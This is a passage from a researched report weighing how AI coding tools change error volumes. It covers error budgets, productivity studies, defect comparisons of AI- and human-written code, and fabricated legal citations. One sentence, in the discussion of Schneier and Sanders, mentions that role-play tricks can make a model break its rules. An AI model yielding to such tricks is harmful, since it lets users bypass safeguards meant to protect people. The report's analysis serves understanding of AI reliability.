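The people who build a service and the people who keep it running therefore agree on a target, such as 99.9% availability over 30 days. That target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, which is called the error budget. While some of the budget remains, the team can release often and try risky changes. Once it runs out, the team stops launching features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

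Suppose a team makes 40 releases in 30 days, 5% of them fail, and each failure takes the service down for 15 minutes. The two failures use 30 minutes of its downtime budget. With AI, the team makes 80 releases and 5% still fail. The four failures use 60 minutes, which exceeds the budget. But if the team learns to revert a bad release in 8 minutes, the four failures use only 32 minutes, and it can keep making 80 releases within the budget.

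The allowance does not grow with output, so it is a stricter standard than the change fail rate, which stayed at 5% throughout this example.

A sensible budget also reflects the value of speed and the harm a failure would do. A 99% target allows an internal reporting tool 7.2 hours of failure in 30 days, while a 99.99% target allows a payment system 4.3 minutes. If AI lets a small firm build a tool it could not otherwise afford, its staff may gladly accept several hours of failure a month.

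An error budget covers only the failures its designers chose to measure. Knight's router sent out mistaken orders for about 45 minutes, slightly longer than the 43 minutes of downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows over 30 days. But the router was running the whole time, so none of those minutes would have counted as downtime.

### Who pays, and how much

A service can stay within its error budget and still treat some customers unfairly. If it measures availability across all requests, it can meet a 99.9% target every month and never work for one customer in a thousand. The company that sets the target also benefits from faster releases, while its customers suffer the outages. Robodebt was an extreme case, in which the government wanted the savings and people on benefits had to prove that they owed nothing.

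Economists sometimes judge such trade-offs by the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. An argument that weighs the value of extra output against the cost of extra errors relies on a similar standard. It is more convincing when the winners actually compensate the losers, for instance when a company refunds customers after an outage.

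This objection is weak against Waymo's record on city streets. Pedestrians, who gain nothing from somebody else's taxi ride, have 93% fewer injury crashes than the human rate would predict, and cyclists have 86% fewer. The objection is stronger on freeways, where the people at risk included road workers. The 82% figure leaves out freeway driving, so it doesn't show that road workers are safer.

Jonathan Adkins runs the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the human record. He also argues, in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, that data from millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video". He is right about common kinds of crash on roads where the cars have driven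 a lot. But getting such data for freeways would have required the cars to keep driving into work zones until enough people got hurt. It was reasonable for California's regulator to act on the pattern of incidents it had.

Rare disasters are a separate problem because most teams haven't experienced one. Suppose an ordinary error costs $1,000, but one in 10,000 costs $100 million. The true average is about $11,000 per error. A team that has made 1,000 errors has a 90% chance of having seen only ordinary ones, in which case it will think its errors cost $1,000 each. If AI then allows it to make 10,000 more at the same odds, it has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, which could bankrupt the firm and end any benefit from its higher output.

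Even Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show whether they reduce deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Crashes that kill or seriously injure someone are common enough to compare. Waymo had about three, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. That is a larger reduction than for minor crashes, so Waymo's low overall crash rate does not hide a rise in severe ones.

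Software teams seldom have that much evidence about their worst failures. They can limit the damage in advance, for example by releasing each change to a small share of users first and denying agents permission to delete live data.

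## How much more software AI users produce and release

Extra work can multiply errors only if people who use AI do more work, and in the first careful experiment with experienced programmers, they did less. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 246 tasks by 16 developers on mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

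The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, though they had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Someone that much slower finishes about 16% fewer tasks in a day, so they would make fewer mistakes in total unless they made more per task. The developers' misjudgement is also a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI has made them.

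The tools in that trial are now several generations old. METR (2026), the research group behind it, started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals ranging from a large saving to a 9% slowdown.

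METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Leaving out a few such jobs can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer keeps the last task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

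METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

### From lines of code to releases

Researchers who use records of ordinary work don't have to persuade anyone to give up AI, but they must account for people choosing when to adopt it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on the use of its AI tools. They estimated separate effects for autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; "sync" agents, which edit files while the developer supervises; and "async" agents,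 which work on a task unsupervised and then submit a pull request.

The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time one year earlier, then compared how their output changed (a difference-in-differences design). They chose comparison developers from the previous year because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. Each comparison developer also had to have submitted a pull request on the matching date, because people tend to adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period.

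The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had passed. The last column applies the break-even rule to the combined figures to show how far errors per unit would have to fall to keep total errors constant.

| Unit of work | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | Combined | Break-even fall in errors per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times | 94% |
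| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times | 74% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3 times | 23% |

The combined figures are the sum of three separate estimates, so they describe a hypothetical developer who gets the full benefit of every tool. The percentages also give every developer equal weight. With sync agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, but by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. Weighting each quarter by its usual activity suggests that total commits rose by about 70%, not 109%. The lower figure is more useful for counting errors because busy developers account for more of the extra commits.

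Some of the rise might reflect busy periods rather than AI. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% rise, some of which it may have caused. Even if busy periods explained an increase as large as Docker's, most of the effect of sync agents would remain. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the effect grew sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. Current agents may therefore have larger effects than the table shows.

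### Which unit do errors follow?

Demirer and colleagues did not count defects, and their only evidence on quality is indirect, from app ratings and downloads. The table therefore shows how much more opportunity there is for error. If each line of code is as likely to contain a defect as before, a developer with all three tools would produce 17 times as many defects, but the increase would be about 30% if defects rise only with the number of releases.

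Counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the risk. Before the developers in the study adopted agents, they changed an average of about 26,000 lines a week in about six commits. Nobody writes that much by hand, so the count must include files that they copied, moved or generated automatically. Agents can also write more code than a person would for the same job. And some mistakes, such as misunderstanding what a customer wants, have little to do with how long the code is.

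Release counts, by contrast, can understate the increase in output, because each release can contain more changes. With 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, the average release would contain about twice as many commits as before. The release figures also exclude most of the sample, because they leave out developers who had published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. Developers can also deploy new code to a website many times a day without publishing a GitHub release.

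Commits and pull requests are probably the best measure of opportunities for error, since teams usually test and review work at that level. By that measure, heavy adopters seem to have about two to three times as many opportunities as before, and the most productive developers, who do most of the work, seem to be at the lower end of that range.

### Why so much code leads to so few releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling percentages with a weak-link model, in which the slowest stage of a process limits the whole. Each stage combines work from the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or planning a release.

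The elasticity of substitution measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort at a stage such as review. At zero, the stage needs code and effort in fixed proportions, so more code adds nothing unless people also do more reviewing. Above 1, enough code can make up for limited human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

If the work that reaches a stage grows g-fold and human effort stays the same, then at their estimates the stage's output grows by a factor of:

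**(0.75 × g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)**

The 0.75 means a 1% increase in arriving work initially raises output by about 0.75%. The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.

If AI doubles the amount of code waiting for review while reviewers work the same hours, the amount of reviewed code rises by only 43%. If AI triples the code, the rise is 53%, and it can't exceed 59% however much code there is. Each later stage reduces the gain in the same way. Over the five steps from lines of code to releases, an initial gain of 100% shrinks to 43%, 25%, 17%, 11% and finally 8%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

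The model fits the autocomplete results well, but Demirer and colleagues used those results to choose its two numbers and assumed that both were the same at every stage. For sync agents, the model predicts too small a rise in files, commits and pull requests. They attribute the shortfall to agents helping with those later stages as well as with writing code. If so, the limit on releases is temporary and will loosen as AI takes on more of the reviewing and planning.

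The number of releases might also have stayed low without any bottleneck. If a team that releases a new version every Friday doubles its output, it will still release only once a week, even if every change passes review the day it is written. A count of releases can't distinguish this team from one with a long queue of unreviewed code.

Where approval is a bottleneck, it holds back errors as well as good software, because unapproved code does not reach users. Managers can clear the queue by having AI or extra staff do the same checks, which lets more good software reach users. If they drop a check instead, as the Robodebt scheme did, more errors also get through.

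### More apps, but not more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores to see whether the extra work reached the public. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps came out each month from 2023 to early 2025, and the number rose to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play partly recovered after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no increase.

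Each month's new apps combined attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier months' apps had, even where far more apps were released. On Apple's App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. This may be because the new apps are worse or because people have limited attention.

Bugs in these apps add to the total number of errors, but an app that nobody opens rarely harms anyone, so most of the growth in new apps may matter little for users. However, the figures leave out updates to established apps, where one fault can affect millions of people.

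### Gains inside companies

Public GitHub includes many hobby projects, so records from large employers are a better guide to professional work. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 engineers at Microsoft for 43 weeks in 2025. It compared each engineer's weeks with one another, so its results can't be due to better engineers using more AI. It also adjusted for hours spent in coding tools and web browsers, since people may use more AI and finish more work when they are busy.

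In their weeks of heaviest Copilot use, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks when they did not use it. They completed 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 21% more in weeks of light use. If the whole relationship is causal, Copilot raised output by about 23% on average across all weeks, including the roughly one-third in which engineers did not use it.

Heilman and colleagues ran seven tests of other explanations. If people were just more energetic in weeks when they used AI, then using Copilot in Word or Excel should also have coincided with more pull requests, but it made almost no difference. If whole teams were busy at the same time, an engineer's Copilot use should have predicted their colleagues' output, and it barely did. Engineers were not splitting the same work into smaller pieces either, since the gain was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that changed seven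 or more files. This suggests that the number of pull requests may understate how much additional code there is to check for errors.

None of these tests can rule out that engineers used Copilot in weeks when their tasks were easier. But a later study at the same company, using a different method, also found a moderate gain. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. It used the output of engineers who had adopted neither agent to estimate what adopters would have produced without the agents. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

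Most of these engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to older tools. The increase had not clearly faded after almost four months. To keep total errors constant, errors per pull request would have to fall by 19%, much less than the 60% needed in the GitHub data. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and they acknowledge that their measure may miss harm to quality.

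Heavier use of AI doesn't lead to a matching rise in output. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, over five weeks in summer 2026. It measured AI use in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI providers charge for. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the heaviest users used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the lightest.

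Much of that use did not involve writing code. In a separate survey of JetBrains employees, people in technical jobs reported in 89% of their assessments of an agent that they had used it that week for other work, such as research, analysis or planning. This limits what any of these studies can show about errors. A mistaken analysis may lead a team to build the wrong product even if the code has no faults, and a count of errors per commit would miss that mistake.

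### Typical teams and exceptional ones

Averages can also hide how unevenly the gains are spread. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) draws on 28.7 million workflows (automated builds and tests) from 28 days in September 2025. The average number of workflows per day was 59% higher than a year earlier. The median team's increase was only 4%, and the bottom quarter of teams had none, while the top 5% nearly doubled their workflows.

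The median team ran 15% more workflows on feature branches, which hold work in progress, but 7% fewer on the main branch. Even at the top 10% level, main-branch activity rose by only 1%, and only the top 5% had a substantial increase, of 26%. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) found a similar pattern several months later, with the median team's feature-branch activity up 7.7% from a year earlier and its main-branch activity flat.

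So the typical CircleCI customer had little or no extra output to multiply errors. Its main branch could still get worse if each change became more likely to fail, and there was some sign of this. The share of main-branch workflows that succeeded fell from the mid-80s in earlier years to 70.8% in 2025, then recovered to 76.7% in the second-quarter data. But a failed workflow may mean the tests caught a fault before it reached users, or the test itself was broken.

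A workflow is also a poor unit of output, since one change can trigger several and some teams run them on a schedule. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that the top group's workflows lasted an average of six seconds, too short for most meaningful tests, and that a single team running about 130,000 a day could distort the averages. One such team would not distort the medians. CircleCI did not compare teams that use AI with teams that don't, so it is inferring that the growth came from AI. It also sells tools for the testing problem it describes.

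### Forty-five times the code

Anthropic's engineers, who use the company's own models, each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the company's amended filing for its stock-market listing. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

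This is far above even the GitHub estimate for lines of code, and it is evidence that the volume of code can grow enormously when a company builds its work around agents. It doesn't mean that each engineer delivers 45 times as much useful software, and it doesn't measure how much of the code lasted, how much replaced older code or how many faults it contained. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, similarly objects that an earlier Anthropic study's count of merged pull requests measures volume, not productivity.

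The company's definition of code could also change the result a great deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed earlier that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged lines nearer to 50%, though the share could approach 90% if the count included any useful code, such as scripts that staff ran only once.

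How much of the additional code is released also affects how many errors reach customers. If all of it went into products and errors rose in proportion to the volume of code, Anthropic would need to cut its error rate by about 98% to keep the number of errors per engineer constant. If much of it consists of experiments and scripts that staff run once and throw away, most of the errors in that code would never reach a customer.

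## Whether AI systems and people make the same kinds of error

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders doubt that checks designed for human mistakes will work as well on AI. They point out that people usually go wrong at the edge of what they know, so one mistake in calculus is a sign of others. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often recognize when they don't know enough. Institutions take advantage of these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers before they lose concentration, and surgical teams count their instruments before they close a wound.

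On this account, a language model makes mistakes at seemingly random times and on any subject, and states them as confidently as its correct answers. A model that analyses a company's profits well may still make an absurd mistake about money in the next step. If this is right, the extra output from AI would bring new kinds of error that nobody has learned to look for, rather than multiply the errors workers already make.

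The essay offers examples but no measurements, and it describes the models of early 2025. Schneier and Sanders concede that some odd AI behaviour is more human than it looks. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes people's answers to opinion polls. Some of the tricks that make a model break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people. Users can also check an AI system by asking it the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which few employees would tolerate.

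Their argument is about what the mistakes are, when they happen, and whether anything warns of them. The large comparisons of AI-written and human-written code deal almost entirely with what the mistakes are, so they can test only part of the argument.

### Broad and fine categories

Contrary to Schneier and Sanders, CodeRabbit inferred that "humans and AI make the same kinds of mistakes" from a comparison of 470 pull requests from open-source projects. No category of issue appeared only in the 320 that AI had helped to write, though these averaged 10.83 issues each, against 6.45 for the other 150.

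Categories such as logic, readability and error handling are so broad that almost any two groups of programmers would have errors in every one. The 150 human pull requests contained nearly 1,000 issues in total, so an empty category would have been surprising.

CodeRabbit's own ratios show that the mix of issues differed between the two groups. The AI group had 68% more issues overall and 75% more logic errors, so logic errors made up about the same share of the total in both groups. But readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI group, so their share was at least about 80% larger. Excessive reading and writing of data, a rare fault that slows programs down, was about eight times as common.

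The comparison has other weaknesses. CodeRabbit looked for signs that AI had helped with a pull request and treated the rest as human work. Some of the "human" pull requests probably contained AI code, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. CodeRabbit also counted issues per pull request without adjusting for length. If the AI pull requests were 68% longer, the two groups would have had the same number of issues per line. CodeRabbit, which sells review tools, devised the categories itself.

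Standard classification schemes make it easier to compare results, and *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) uses two. The first, Orthogonal Defect Classification, sorts faults by the correction they need. A program that uses a variable before giving it a value needs a corrected assignment, a loop that never ends needs a change to the algorithm, and a program that ignores a failed operation needs a better check. The study's three other types cover how parts of a program call each other, the timing of tasks that run at once, and how the code is organised into functions and classes.

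The second, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), is a catalogue of hundreds of security weaknesses, such as code that lets an attacker run commands on the computer.

Standard categories still leave room for judgement. Improta and colleagues had to assign 834 warning rules from three static-analysis tools to the six defect types by hand. They classified an input that a function never uses as an assignment fault in Python but as an organisation fault in C, although the mistake is the same.

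### The same functions, written by people and by models

Improta and colleagues collected 787,562 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) that people had written in Python, Java or C for public projects. They gave three AI models the description and opening line of each function, had them write the rest, and ran the same analysis tools on every version. Since the models and the people wrote code for the same jobs, the results can't be due to people giving AI easier or harder work.

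The AI-written functions were about half as long as the human-written ones. In C, for example, human functions averaged 26 lines and AI functions 11. The researchers suspect that the models left out error handling and code for unusual cases, but there were too many functions to test whether they worked.

The warnings about human and AI code also differed. Nearly half of those about human Java code concerned algorithms, often because a function had too many branches, which tends to happen after years of additions. The models' Java code more often contained leftover debugging messages and unused inputs. In Python, unused inputs accounted for 6% of the warnings about human code and between 18% and 37% of those about AI code, depending on the model.

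The experiment's design probably caused some of this difference. The models had to accept every input in the function's opening line, so a model that wrote a simpler function was bound to leave some of them unused. They also couldn't see the rest of the project. Almost half of the warnings about human Python code came from a single rule against using the internal parts of another class. Programmers in large projects often break this rule on purpose.

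The security results depended on the language. In Python, OpenAI's model wrote code open to command injection, which lets an attacker run commands, six times as often as people did (13,419 findings against 2,243). In both Python and Java, all three models wrote more insecure functions than people did.

Human C code had 13,565 of the most serious findings, while the models' code had between 5,941 and 11,491, depending on the model. C programmers have to manage the computer's memory themselves, and half of the findings in human C code were buffer overflows, in which a program can write past the end of the space set aside for its data. The models produced fewer of these, but all of them produced more race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

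The contrast between people and AI is less clear in the detailed results. The five most common warnings about human C code were also the five most common for two of the three models, though in different proportions. The models also differed greatly from one another. Security weaknesses appeared in 20% of DeepSeek-Coder's Java functions, 6% of Qwen2.5-Coder's and 3% of those written by people.

### A newer model makes more human mistakes

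These models are old. The OpenAI model tested on Python and Java was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the early days of ChatGPT. When Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the functions, most of the difference in ordinary defects disappeared.

Claude's functions were almost as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and 79% as long in C. They received 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human versions. The mix of defect types was also close to that of the human code, without the earlier excess of boilerplate faults.

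Claude's code still had security weaknesses, with at least one in 30.2% of functions, compared with 22.7% for people. Most of the gap came from Python, where Claude had serious weaknesses in 15 of 200 functions and people had them in three. Command injection was among the main causes, as it had been for the older models.

The 600 functions came from a deliberately hard set. A task qualified only if at least two of the older models had produced code with three or more findings each and at least one type of fault in common. The human version did not have to be faulty. This selection probably worked against AI, so Claude's result on defects is more impressive, and its extra security weaknesses may overstate the gap in everyday work.

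There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the human functions were public and Claude may have seen some of them in training. Improta and colleagues argue that memorised code would make AI look more like people, and so cannot explain the differences they found in the older models. They are right, but memorisation might explain some of the similarity they found between Claude and people.

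The test also gives some evidence that AI mistakes may be more predictable than Schneier and Sanders suggest. On 62.8% of the tasks, Claude's code had the type of defect that the older models had shared. Much of that overlap could be chance, since there were only six defect types. But among tasks that qualified because of a shared security weakness, Claude repeated the weakness 47.7% of the time, which is hard to attribute to chance because the CWE catalogue lists so many weaknesses. Some tasks make a particular mistake more likely. For instance, any author asked to write a function that runs a system command could introduce a command injection vulnerability. A reviewer who knows this has some idea of where to look, even if the model's output shows no sign of doubt.

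### AI code that developers kept

Programmers usually look at the rest of the project before accepting a model's first attempt at a function. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, therefore studied AI code that developers had included in real projects. They searched GitHub for comments crediting a tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and worked out which function or file each comment described. They checked samples by hand and found that they had correctly identified AI code for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

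The study compared each piece of AI code with human code of similar length from the same project and in the same language. The human examples came from a period after the project had stopped growing quickly but before its first known use of AI, to avoid including unlabelled AI code.

AI code had 10.04 warnings per 1,000 lines, 26% fewer than the 13.56 in human code. The rates of high-risk warnings were almost equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code. The two most common categories were the same in both groups, and both cover code that has no effect, such as a value the program stores and never uses. They made up 44.6% of the CWE findings in AI code and 51.0% in human code. If the same shares apply to all the warnings, code that has no effect accounts for more than two-thirds of the gap between the groups.

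Among the less common warnings, AI code had relatively more problems with handling errors and writing logs, while human code had relatively more with releasing resources and exposing information. Human code also contained more passwords and access keys. But on more than 50 measures of size and structure, the differences were small or undetectable, far smaller than a halving of function length.

Mao and colleagues suggest that developers revise AI code until it fits the project. The similarity may also come from how the study found AI code, which was through comments that credit a tool. People who write such comments may be more careful than those who don't, and they may use AI mostly for small, self-contained jobs. Matching the AI and human code on length does not make the jobs equally difficult. The human code was also older, and standards may have improved since. So the study shows that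 AI code can be similar to the code around it, but developers who let an agent submit its own pull requests may get different results.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Mao and colleagues found that AI code had fewer warnings than human code in Python and Java and more in C, which seems to contradict Improta and colleagues in every language the two studies share. Much of the conflict over C arises because Improta and colleagues counted findings per function, and their AI functions were much shorter than the human ones. The table shows their totals for the OpenAI models divided by the average length of a function.

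| Language | Improta and colleagues: security findings per function, AI relative to human | The same findings per line | Mao and colleagues: all warnings per line, AI relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1.6 times | 2.9 times | Lower |
| Java | 2.6 times | 4.0 times | Lower |
| C | 0.8 times | 1.5 times | Higher |

AI code does worse in C in both studies when findings are counted per line. The change is smaller for the most serious findings, where code from OpenAI's model still had about 20% fewer per line than people's code. Counting per function is fairer if the shorter code does the whole job, but if it leaves parts out, a count per line is fairer. There is no way to choose between the two counts without tests of whether the functions work.

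Dividing by lines of code widens the disagreement between the two studies for Python and Java. The most likely explanation is that one study examined raw output from models working without context, while the other examined code that developers had kept. The age of the models also matters, since Claude's Java code was not clearly less secure than the human versions. The studies also used different security scanners, each of which misses problems the other would find.

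Adjusting for the size of pull requests could change CodeRabbit's result in either direction. In the 2025 Faros data, the average pull request was 154% larger in periods of high AI use. If CodeRabbit's AI pull requests were that much larger than the human ones, they would have had about a third fewer issues per line. But Mao and colleagues found that commits with AI code were smaller than other commits. If the same was true of CodeRabbit's pull requests, the gap per line would be wider than the one CodeRabbit reported.

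Few of these warnings are known to be real defects. A function with an unused input usually works, and breaking the rule against accessing another class's internal parts may be a sensible decision. Nobody in these studies checked which warnings caused trouble for users, though records of reverts and bug fixes come closer to showing this.

The methods are also biased towards finding that AI and people make the same kinds of error. Static-analysis tools look for patterns that their designers chose in advance, mostly by studying human code. If a model's code doesn't do what the customer wants, or contains a mistake that no rule describes, the tools will not flag it. They could show that AI makes known kinds of mistakes more or less often than people do, but they would miss many of the strange mistakes that worry Schneier and Sanders.

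Sorting mistakes by what catches them is the most useful way to understand how many escape. Extra unused inputs have little effect on d, the share of errors a team catches, because a free tool flags them in seconds whoever wrote the code. Command injection is more worrying because, although security scanners can find it, a team whose programmers seldom made that mistake may never have installed one.

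### Invented court cases

The law provides a clearer example of an error that people rarely made without AI. Lawyers have long misquoted judgments and cited ones that a higher court had overturned. But citing a judgment that never existed, complete with names and quotations, normally required a lawyer to invent it on purpose. A language model can produce such a citation without anyone intending it, because its output can look like a citation whether or not the case exists.

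The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. This fits what Schneier and Sanders wrote about confidence, since a person who had invented a case would probably have hesitated when a judge asked to see it.

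Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in 2025 to find out how common the problem was. By late December it contained about 712 decisions, some 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate list of confirmed and suspected British cases reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

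The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by the time of Robert's article. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, but late additions could explain part of it. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases for earlier years, about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Charlotin has apparently kept finding older decisions, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

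Even the full total is small beside the number of lawsuits. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compared an earlier count of 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the United States since the start of 2023. That works out to one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio notes that this leaves out false citations nobody caught. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI, so the rate among AI-assisted filings must be higher, though nobody knows by how much. Charlotin told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered".

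Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes that Charlotin's database covers invented cases but also false quotations, misrepresented judgments and outdated law, all mistakes that lawyers made before AI. The cause of an error is sometimes uncertain. Spain's Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer who had cited 19 non-existent rulings, but Charlotin records that the court thought disorganised use of a legal database might be to blame. Because he collects only cases that involve AI, his figures can't show how often people cited non-existent judgments before AI.

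Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found that references to non-existent work rose sharply after language models came into wide use. Yin conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 of them in 2025 alone. They were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose wording suggested AI help. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them. Reviewers were used to judging whether a reference was relevant and had little reason to check that it existed.

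But an unfamiliar error can be easy to catch once somebody builds a check for it. Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, has a program that checks every citation in a document against more than 18 million real ones and flags those it can't find. A lookup like this can't show that a real case doesn't support the point a lawyer cites it for. Somebody has to read the judgment to find that out, as they did before AI.

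The mistakes that AI systems still make in legal work seem to be becoming more like those lawyers make. The Fifth Circuit, an American appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped a strong argument or conceded a point for no reason. Tired or inexperienced lawyers do all of these things. Checking a database of overturned cases can catch the first error, but only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can notice the other two.

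## Error rates of AI-written and human-written changes in real projects

Seven recent studies use the public history of open-source projects to compare AI-written changes with human-written ones, or projects before and after they adopted AI.

None of these studies directly measures e, the number of errors per change. The merged changes they examine had usually passed review and testing, so the results are closer to r, the escaped-error rate per change. If reviewers reject more of the agents' work than of people's, the agents' merged changes could look as reliable as people's even though the agents made more mistakes.

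### Four imperfect signs of an error

No project has a complete list of its own errors, so researchers count things that errors tend to leave behind.

Reverts are the most direct sign of a faulty change, because a team that undoes a change has decided it is better off without it. But teams also revert working features they no longer want, and they often patch a faulty change instead of undoing it. Researchers usually find reverts by searching commit messages, so they miss cases where a developer rewrites the code without mentioning a revert.

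Researchers find bug fixes in a similar way, by searching for words such as "fix", "bug" and "error". A bug fix shows that somebody repaired a mistake, but not who made it or when. A project may have more fixes because its code got worse, or because an agent has started clearing a backlog of old bugs. If researchers report fixes as a share of all commits, the share also rises when other work slows down.

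Static-analysis tools can flag possible defects that nobody has noticed, and researchers can run them on the code from any date in a project's history. Many of the warnings are not real defects, though. The number of warnings also grows as a project gets bigger, so a rise is evidence of worse code only if warnings grew faster than the code did.

The SZZ method, named after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, is meant to find the change that caused a bug. It takes the lines that a bug fix altered or deleted, finds the last earlier commit that touched them, and labels that commit "bug-inducing". This can be the wrong commit. If Ben got line 40 wrong in January, Ana changed only its spacing in March, and a later fix corrects it, SZZ labels Ana's commit. If the bug was a missing check, the fix may only add lines, so there are no altered or deleted lines to trace.

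*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) uses a version of SZZ to identify commits that caused bugs. In a test the paper cites, that version found 67% of the bug-causing commits, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had caused bugs.

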